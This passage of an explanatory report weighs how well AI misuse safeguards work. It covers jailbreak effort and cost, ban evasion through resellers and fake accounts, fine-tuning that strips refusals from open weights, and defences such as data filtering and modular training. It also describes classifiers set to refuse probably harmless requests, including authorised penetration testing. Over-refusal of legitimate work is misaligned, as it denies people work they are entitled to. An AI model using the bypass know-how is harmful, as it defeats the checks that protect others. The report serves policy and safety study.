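Published results usually give only the effort needed to get past the safeguards, not curves like these. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests safeguards in partnership with leading companies, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by December 2025. It reports that the answers obtained with these jailbreaks were almost as accurate as those from a similar model without safeguards.

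Safeguards now take more effort to break, however. AISI compared two models released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. It doesn't name the models, so they may not be two generations of the same product.

Protection also varies by subject within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Companies have concentrated their extra classifiers on a few subjects. Greater capability alone doesn't make a model much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation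 in resistance to attack.

Getting hacking help from at least one leading product has since become harder. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then the newest ChatGPT. But hours of human work may become a less useful measure as attackers automate the search for jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

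The obstacle can also be measured in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares four models using an automated toolkit and several hundred thousand prompts. The paper counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
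| Grok 4.5 | $24 for hacking alone, $58 for one that worked in every subject tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably above $14,000 |

These costs are for an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Some of the novices in the uplift model, who have up to $30,000 to spend, could afford even $14,000. Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since the test.

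OpenAI reports that its newer model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes the gain to new training, so the gain probably comes more from the model's own refusals than from the classifiers around it. That would help explain why Sol did poorly in this test but held out against FAR.AI's attacks.

Anthropic reported that participants in an outside bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate as critical for the next version, Fable 5.1.

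That rating comes from a draft scale that Anthropic proposed because the time taken to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much damage it could do. The scale scores each jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. Anthropic illustrates the first with a software flaw called Log4Shell. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner can already detect the flaw. The scale thus measures marginal risk, so a jailbreak can become less severe as other tools improve, even if nobody fixes it.

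### What honest users and providers pay

Some wrongful refusals are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band a safety margin. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier, so when the margin is wide, they reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Under this policy, Anthropic counts a refusal as a false positive only if it didn't intend to block that kind of request. Blocking debugging or the analysis of security logs is a false positive. Refusing an authorised penetration tester on Fable 5 is not, because Anthropic intends to block penetration testing on that model, even though the tester has done nothing wrong. The false positive rate can therefore fall without helping many honest users.

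Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch, but that its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Like the percentage reductions mentioned earlier, these comparisons don't show what share of honest requests each model blocks. The absolute rates given earlier for the student defenders and for Fable 5 sessions are hard to compare because the first covers only security work and the second covers all uses.

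Classifiers also use computing power, because they are AI systems that have to read the exchanges they check. If they needed, hypothetically, 5% as much computing power as the main model, the provider would need 5% more for every conversation they checked, including innocent ones. Anthropic's two posts on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards give no actual figure, but they do report that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before the launch by moving people from other teams.

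### What detection has caught

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads about misuse come from the company's detection tools, its enforcement staff, partner organisations and public sources. In a 2025 report, Anthropic described combining classifiers with software that summarises large numbers of conversations to find patterns. The people it caught this way included an operator who ran influence campaigns for several clients.

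*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers hacking with a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 after automated safeguards and human investigators found them. About 69% of the users had sought help with developing attack tools, while only 6.5% had used Claude to move between machines inside a network they had entered. Most of this activity was therefore preparation, a stage at which a provider still has some chance of preventing harm.

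Among the users studied, the share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample may not represent everyone Anthropic caught, let alone those it missed.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In several, the misuse was well advanced before the company stopped it.

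| Case | How far it had gone | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage by a group with suspected links to the Russian state | The group had targeted more than 20 organisations and stolen over 300,000 identity records from one government authority | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
| Data theft and extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters gang | Thieves had taken more than a terabyte of data from one company | Anthropic disrupted the operation |
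| Dating apps that passed off AI characters as people | The characters had talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks | Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies, Apple and Google |
| A platform that gave researchers unauthorised access to Claude | Scientists had sought help with making a virus more dangerous | Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days |

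In the theft cases, detection often came too late for the victims. One break-in went from first access to bulk theft within hours, so a review the next day would not have prevented it. In another case, the thieves used a stolen key to an AI service for about three weeks to attack further organisations. Stopping them earlier would have protected some of the later victims, though not the first.

The dating apps were hard to spot for a different reason. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a classifier that reads one conversation at a time would see little evidence of deception. To detect it, the provider has to connect the accounts and find out what the customer is selling.

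In the virus case, a classifier stopped Claude in May 2026 from helping with a grant application for work that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such work can help vaccine developers, but the applicants planned to do it at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. The company found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it doesn't offer Claude.

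After the bans, the operator soon regained access and began sending sensitive biology questions to more permissive models from other companies. The classifier had worked as intended, but neither the block nor the bans stopped the virus research, and Claude later helped edit the written results.

Blocks sometimes reduce the help people get. A researcher working on bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 for several weeks, apparently because stronger models would have blocked the work. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. In two other cases, Anthropic's biology classifier let research on toxins through by design, because the same work could lead to medicines. Anthropic concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to verified users.

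Few suspicious-looking projects turn out to be alarming. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research efforts, and most were ordinary civilian science.

The total number of bans is a poor measure of serious misuse. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), but that total covers many kinds of violation, including use from unsupported countries. It also counts accounts rather than people, so a person banned on ten accounts is counted ten times.

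### Fake accounts in their thousands

The best evidence on how well account checks work comes from companies that tried to copy Claude through *distillation*, which means training a weaker AI model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic prohibits others from distilling Claude without permission and doesn't sell access to it in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of secretly training their own models on Claude's outputs. They allegedly used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of roughly 670 per account. They went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

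Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. The accused companies had not responded publicly when TechInformed reported the story. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions too, according to Just Security. Both Anthropic and OpenAI compete with DeepSeek, and Anthropic used the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

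In response, Anthropic strengthened its checks on the account types fraudsters used most, such as those for students and start-ups. In its September report, Anthropic nevertheless attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, over nine times the February total. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. The checks clearly didn't keep a determined company out, but the increase doesn't prove that they got worse, since Anthropic may have become better at finding fake accounts.

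A person planning an attack has far less money than Alibaba but can use the same resellers. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used Claude Opus 5 for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A ban may cause almost no delay for someone who can switch resellers this easily.

An individual may also be harder to detect than a distillation campaign. Anthropic could recognise distillation because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of similar requests. A person who sends 50 questions through a reseller, where they are mixed with other customers' requests, leaves no such pattern.

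Stricter checks on who can use a model may work better. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were open only to approved organisations. The checks may have kept distillers away, or they may have got enough from models that were easier to access. Anthropic can now also require suspicious users to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

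### Misuse that the figures miss

Red-team tests can make safeguards look weaker or stronger than they are. Expert testers are more skilled than most novices, and they can choose the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers to particular questions. But testers are few, usually work for a limited time and have to obey the law, while a popular model has millions of users, any of whom might find a jailbreak and share it.

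Undetected misuse is even harder to estimate. A company could try by planting test accounts that imitate misusers, without telling the staff who review suspicious activity. If the staff caught 40 of 100 planted accounts, then catching 832 real misusers would suggest a total of about 2,080. The estimate would be too low if real misusers hid better than the testers, as professional spies probably would.

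Anthropic says in its September report that it found no malicious hacking activity on Fable or Mythos. This fits the view that stronger safeguards work, but Fable was available to the public for only about two of the nine months the report covers. Skilled attackers might also have escaped notice.

Companies judge much of this evidence themselves. After a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic examined the examples. It concluded that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general public information, Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek. That conclusion may well be correct, but Anthropic had an interest in reaching it. Outside testing by AISI and FAR.AI helps check such claims, although neither organization can see how much misuse a company has missed.

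Even a very strong safeguard on one model does less to prevent misuse if attackers can switch to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu's employees then switched, it says, to Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another US company because they considered those models less well protected. An attacker who can choose freely among the models that FAR.AI tested can pick one that costs $58 to break instead of one that costs $14,000. Making Fable 5 harder to break therefore protects people only from harms that Grok 4.5 and other weakly guarded models can't help with equally well.

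## What friction remains once model weights can be downloaded?

Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer never contacts the developer's servers, so the developer can't block or log their requests. The remaining friction comes from the cost and trouble of running the model, and from anything the developer did to the weights before releasing them. Others, such as cloud companies and the victims of attacks, have to detect misuse instead.

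### Which safeguards survive

| Safeguard | On a hosted model | On a private copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Work until someone finds a jailbreak | Come with the weights, but further training can remove them |
| Classifiers | Check requests and answers | Run only if the user chooses to run them |
| Logs | The company can keep them | The developer receives nothing |
| Account bans | End a user's access | There is no account to close |
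| Updates | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who install them |
| Recall | The company can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

A developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. It can delete its own upload, but anyone who already has the file can keep it and pass on copies that work exactly as well as the original. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". If the developer releases a better version, honest users will often install it, but someone who likes the old version's flaws has no reason to switch.

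Refusals are easy to remove because of how developers add them. A model gains most of its knowledge during *pretraining*, a long first stage of learning from an enormous amount of text. Developers usually teach it to refuse in a much shorter later stage, which changes its behaviour but leaves most of the knowledge in place. More training of the same kind, called *fine-tuning*, can reverse that change at a tiny fraction of the original cost. Özcan and colleagues add that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to their own work.

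If one person removes a model's refusals and shares the altered copy, everyone who downloads it avoids the refusals with no extra effort. The developer of a hosted model can repair its safeguards after a universal jailbreak appears online, but the altered copy keeps working for as long as anyone has it.

### What it costs to run Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the most capable open-weight models, on 27 July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses only 104 billion of them at a time, but the set keeps changing, so a computer has to hold them all in fast memory. The files came to about 1,561 gigabytes when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them. Downloading them over a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about a day and a half.

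Kimi K3's weights are free to download, but the hardware needed to run them is expensive. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of a popular program for running models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, on which the model barely fits. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, cites an official recommendation of at least 64 chips, at a cost of more than 17 million yuan (around $2.4 million). At full load, the 64 chips would draw nearly 45 kilowatts, far more than an ordinary home can supply.

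Renting is much cheaper. Hyperstack ran Kimi K3 on 32 older chips for a total of $64 an hour. At that price, a novice with the $30,000 assumed in the uplift model could run Kimi K3 for about 470 hours, or nearly twelve 40-hour weeks. Kimi K3 was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started, but Hyperstack sells this service, so it has a reason to make the job look easy.

Sending requests to a company that already hosts the model is cheaper still. *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万* (张, 2026) lists several hosting companies outside China, including Fireworks and Together AI, that supported Kimi K3 on the day of its release. Moonshot's own service charges $15 per million *tokens* (short pieces of text) that the model writes. A hundred 10,000-token answers would cost about $15, plus a smaller charge for the questions.

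| Way of using Kimi K3 | Approximate cost | What other companies can see |
|---|---|---|
| Through a hosting company | $15 per million tokens written | The host can read requests and answers |
| On rented chips | $64 an hour | The cloud company knows the customer and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask |
| On one's own chips | Up to $2.4 million | Almost nothing |

Few people can afford the hardware to run Kimi K3 privately, though almost anyone can afford to use it through a company that might notice what they do. The cost of hardware also gives the model's refusals some protection, because fine-tuning a model this large normally takes more memory than running it. That protection ends if somebody with enough hardware publishes a version without them and a careless host offers it to customers.

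Skill is a weaker obstacle than money because beginners can copy solutions that experts have shared. A beginner couldn't work out how to spread a 2.8-trillion-parameter model across many chips, but vLLM has published the commands for doing it.

### How quickly the cost falls

The cost of running a model at a given level of ability falls fast, mostly because developers learn to build smaller models that do as well as older, larger ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found in August 2025 that a single gaming chip costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. If that pace continued, a model as good as Kimi K3 would run by about the middle of 2027 on such a chip, which would cost nearly a thousand times less than the 64 chips.

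That may be too fast. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the delay in real work may be somewhat longer. In a 2026 talk published by AI Engineer, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a gaming chip would run the equivalent of GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face staff used to investigate the attack on their company. He called this estimate conservative. As evidence of the trend, he said that a recent model with 27 billion parameters was better than one with 405 billion from a year and a half earlier.

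The best open-weight models have also trailed the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A dangerous ability that first appears in a well-guarded hosted model could therefore appear within months in a model that anyone can download, and in perhaps a year or two in one that runs on a home computer. Hardware cost gives defenders that time to repair software or improve DNA screening, but it can't keep a capability out of reach permanently.

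### Licences and gated downloads

To enforce a licence that forbids misuse, the developer has to discover a violation and be able to sue the person responsible. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but people linked to the Chinese military allegedly used them anyway. Özcan and colleagues cite this case to show how hard such terms are to enforce. A licence may deter a company with assets and a reputation to protect, but a criminal planning extortion has little reason to worry about breach of contract.

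Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 contains little to prevent misuse beyond a requirement to obey the law. Its other conditions are mostly commercial. Under one of them, a business that lets others use the model through its servers needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Moonshot could use these agreements to make large hosts check customers or run classifiers, although the licence doesn't mention either. Smaller hosts and organisations that use the model only internally don't need an agreement.

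A *gated download* requires people to apply before they can get a file. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (discussed below) mention a dataset of hazardous biology texts that researchers have to request. A gate puts off casual users and creates a record of who has the file, but it gets weaker as more people are approved, because any of them could leak the file and let others get it without applying. If 1,000 approved people each had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking a model in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 63%.

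### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could instead make sure the weights never contain the dangerous knowledge. Someone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would then have to teach it, which is harder than removing a refusal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on an unfiltered collection of text and others on versions without documents that might help someone understand biological weapons.

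The filter first flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two and needed no further review. A classifier could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining text.

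The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On one test of knowledge related to biological threats, in which they had to judge each possible answer separately, they did no better than guessing. O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, in 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The models still knew much less than the unfiltered one. By contrast, earlier researchers had consistently undone other defences within several hundred steps.

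This is a large improvement, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost less than $200 at $5 per chip-hour. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the models would resist someone who spent $30,000 or collected better training texts. It also measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what a person would need to make a weapon.

The main weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, the models did well. A user could do the same by connecting a model to a search engine. The researchers reply that the model may then add little, since the person could read the search results directly. That is a good answer for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long project in which the model combines many papers and explains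 them to a beginner.

O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, *circuit breaking*, could help. It trains a model so that dangerous topics disrupt its internal processing. Models with this training did poorly even when a supplied passage contained the answer, but no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied passages. The team also trained models on false information about biological threats, which did not improve on filtering and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

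Honest users probably lose something too. The tests of harmless biology left out virology because it overlapped so much with the removed material, so they didn't measure what a virologist would lose. The method also suits some subjects better than others. A developer can remove papers on making viruses more contagious and keep the rest of biology, but skill at finding security flaws is harder to remove because much of it comes from understanding ordinary code.

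Data filtering has to happen before training, so outsiders can't add it to a finished model. They also may not know whether a model's developer filtered the data. For example, NVIDIA, which offers Kimi K3 to developers, lists the model's training data as undisclosed.

### Training a model to resist alteration

Some researchers leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to make the safeguards hard to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly alters the model during training as an attacker might, then adjusts it to make such changes less effective. If this works, an attacker who downloads the weights needs more time, data and computing to get a useful model.

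Results have been disappointing so far. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working after more training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, even though nobody was trying to break it. They chose not to test one well-known resistant method because it was costly and delicate, and because earlier studies had found that it failed against fine-tuning and made the model's writing less fluent.

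Newer work has not settled the matter. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) concludes that simple attacks can get past these defences. A month later, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) simulated larger attacks during training. Such methods are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and measurements, a problem that *TamperBench* (2026) calls a crisis for the field. *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models. A defence tested only against attacks its inventors chose deserves little confidence, because a real attacker can choose any method.

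### Removing a capability before release

Filtering gives everyone the same ignorant model, including the vaccine researcher who needs the missing knowledge. A developer could train several models on different text, but each would need its own expensive training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to get the same result from one run. The team, mostly from the company AE Studio and with two members from Anthropic, calls its method *gradient-routed auxiliary modules*, or GRAM. It works as follows:

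1. The developer adds small modules to the network, one for each sensitive subject. The rest of the network is a shared core.
2. When the network trains on a virology paper, the virology module always learns from it. The core learns from it only part of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment.
3. When the network trains on ordinary text, the core learns from it. A random module sometimes takes part, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.
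4. After training, the developer removes the modules for any subjects it wants to withhold.

A company could offer the complete model to verified virologists on its own servers and release weights without the virology module. It would have to leave the module out of the released file, because Roland and colleagues found that gradually turning a module back on restored its capability. Switching it off before release would still give everyone the capability.

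To measure what a model had lost, the team compared it with an ordinary model that had learned from all the text:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needs to predict a subject equally well / all the training it received

A ratio of 1 means nothing is missing. A ratio of 0.6 means the altered model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. This can overstate how much virology the altered model still knows, because part of the score comes from general skill with language, which a model can learn without reading any virology.

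The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language that stood in for specialised code. These subjects supplied only about 1% as much text as general sources did. GRAM performed about as well as training five separate filtered models, using a fifth of the computing. A method that tried to erase knowledge after training did much worse, because fine-tuning restored most of it.

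GRAM had its clearest advantage when the team labelled only half of the text by subject. For subjects the model was supposed to lack, the ratio was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the model learns from them. With GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of that learning because it already specialises in the subject, though Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this explanation. The result matters because nobody can label trillions of words without mistakes.

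The models in these experiments differ greatly from the ones people use. Removal became more effective as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and Kimi K3 is 560 times as large as the biggest model tested. The team also doesn't know how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

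The test of whether someone could restore the missing knowledge was also much less demanding than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens, roughly 600 times fewer. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with far more data or computing power could recover part of a missing capability, even from a model that never saw the filtered text. They also acknowledge that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a harmful skill from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

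### What cloud companies can notice

Large models are expensive to run privately, so many users depend on a cloud company that could notice misuse. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe three kinds of monitoring in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells cloud services.

The first is an identity check on customers, which doesn't reveal what they are doing. Critics of earlier proposals argued that such checks would conflict with privacy rules. Stolen accounts and resellers could also defeat these checks, as they have defeated checks on hosted models.

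A cloud company that runs the model for its customers could also have an automated system examine the content of some requests and keep a record only when it finds strong signs of a particular misuse, such as pathogen development. This is much harder when customers rent chips and run the model themselves. *Confidential computing*, which protects data while a computer processes it, would have to improve enough for the company to check for misuse without exposing everything else the customer does. Even then, Goemans and colleagues doubt that monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

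The third method ignores content and looks for unusual patterns of computing. For example, searching a large amount of code for flaws might cause a sudden rise in use. But so might a new product or a legitimate security test, and a careful attacker could spread the work over several weeks or companies. The method would fail altogether if harmful projects stopped needing unusually large amounts of computing.

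Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. Suppose a cloud company has 100,000 honest customers. Its content detector wrongly flags 0.5% of them, and 2% show a suspicious rise in computing. If the two signals were independent, about 10 honest customers would trigger both, compared with 500 who would trigger the content detector. In practice the number triggering both would be higher, because a firm that looks for security flaws all day would tend to trigger both. The company could clear such a firm if it had already verified the firm's work.

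Privacy is a more basic objection. Hospitals and banks often choose open-weight models so that no outsider can read their data, and monitoring would take away much of that benefit. Some would buy their own chips or move to a cloud company that didn't monitor, perhaps in another country. Cloud companies would have to coordinate to prevent such moves. Goemans and colleagues admit that nobody has studied in depth whether cloud monitoring is feasible.

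Monitoring seems easiest to justify at companies that already run a model for the public, because they handle the requests anyway and can add the same classifiers that developers of hosted models use. Monitoring rented chips is harder to justify because the provider would have to inspect work that customers reasonably expect to be private. As running costs fall, more people will be able to avoid both kinds of company by running models on their own hardware.

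### Sharing sites and investigations

Websites that distribute models can remove altered copies that people advertise for harmful uses. Anyone can post the file elsewhere, but removal should still deter casual users, whom small obstacles usually stop. The copies are difficult to find because Hugging Face already had more than 200,000 text-generating models in July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues, and people can't tell what a model will do from its weights without testing it.

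Developers can also watch social media, research papers and code-sharing sites for new ways to make models more capable, and exchange information about threats with other organisations, as Goemans and colleagues suggest. A developer that learned of a dangerous new technique couldn't withdraw its weights, but it could warn likely targets and account for the technique before its next release.

Attacks leave evidence whichever model the attacker used. Hugging Face's log of the July intrusion came from its own systems, so its staff could study the intrusion without an AI provider's records. Police may also be able to follow payments or seize a suspect's computer.

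This evidence usually arrives later than evidence from a model provider would. Hackers who ask a hosted model for help with their tools may reveal themselves before an attack, but if they use a private copy, the first sign may be the break-in itself. A DNA order might still expose a biological weapons project before an attack.

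## Should the most capable open-weight models be withheld?

Nobody can recall weights after their release, so the case for withholding them depends on how much more harm people could do with them than without them, and on how long that difference would last.

Let D be the extra harm per year once anyone can download a model of a certain ability, B the extra benefit per year, and T the number of years until another developer would have released an equally good one. The net effect of a release is

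(B − D) × T

A developer can't justify a harmful release by arguing that a rival will soon publish a similar model. If the wait for that model, T, is short, the release does less harm, but its benefit shrinks in the same proportion. Developers who all use this argument may also underestimate the effect of withholding all their models. If ten companies plan comparable releases a month apart, each release brings the danger forward by only a month, but a rule that held back all ten would delay it for most of a year or longer.

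Irreversibility matters because nobody knows D in advance. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing 20 units of harm a year, and it takes three months to find out. If the model is hosted, the developer can then switch it off, so the expected harm is 0.5 units. If the weights are public and no rival would have matched them for two years, the expected harm is 4 units. (These numbers are invented.)

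### How far open models trail in hacking

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with the earlier closed models that performed about as well. The Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 in June. It did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on 70 short tasks and matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

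The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. CAISI found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

A few months is a larger gap than it sounds. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports another AISI estimate, that the length of hacking task the best models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader can manage tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind about 36% as long. Open models partly make up for this by being cheaper. AISI paid roughly $85 to run a long simulated attack with either Opus model, and estimated the cost at $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model.

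Kimi K3, the very large model from Moonshot AI, set the next record. Moonshot offered it as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two governments' institutes tested it between those dates and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. In another test, the institutes gave each model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and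 Kimi K3 in none.

These results put Kimi K3 well behind the leaders. But it didn't refuse any of this work, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself once someone gave it a way into the network. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the test is weak evidence about attacks on a bank.

### GLM-5.3 and the reaction to it

AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the sudden jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview made in April. GLM-5.3 nearly repeated it in August. Z.ai had let the model practise finding vulnerabilities during training, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the company's own tests, GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model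 has 320 billion parameters. That is about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it needs much less hardware.

On 29 September, Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reported that it produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

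According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights on 25 August. The selected defenders who had used Mythos Preview since April therefore had a head start of about four and a half months. Fasano and colleagues also found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from a comparison that favours guarded models, so outside tests are stronger evidence. They mostly agree with Anthropic. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Japan's AI safety institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The security firm Irregular's results were less alarming. The model completed 3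 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model but behind the leading models (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)). Like GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 seems closer to the leading models at single tasks than at long attacks.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in October that more than a month had passed without anyone publicly attributing a serious attack to GLM-5.3. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models, as Blanco recounts. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of immediate disaster, but investigators may never learn which model an attacker used, because someone who runs a private copy leaves no records with a model provider. The spies in Mandiant's data also stayed hidden for a median of 122 days, so a September break-in might not come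 to light until January.

Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that hackers were already buying purpose-built malicious models, jailbreaks and stolen account keys before GLM-5.2 arrived. The model removed that expense and the risk of a ban. The marginal risk of an open release is therefore smaller than the total harm the model could do, though it's probably larger when the users are beginners, who wouldn't know where to buy those tools.

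### The dispute over a ban

In July 2026, reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models started a public argument about open models in general. The argument led to an industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), the letter eventually had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

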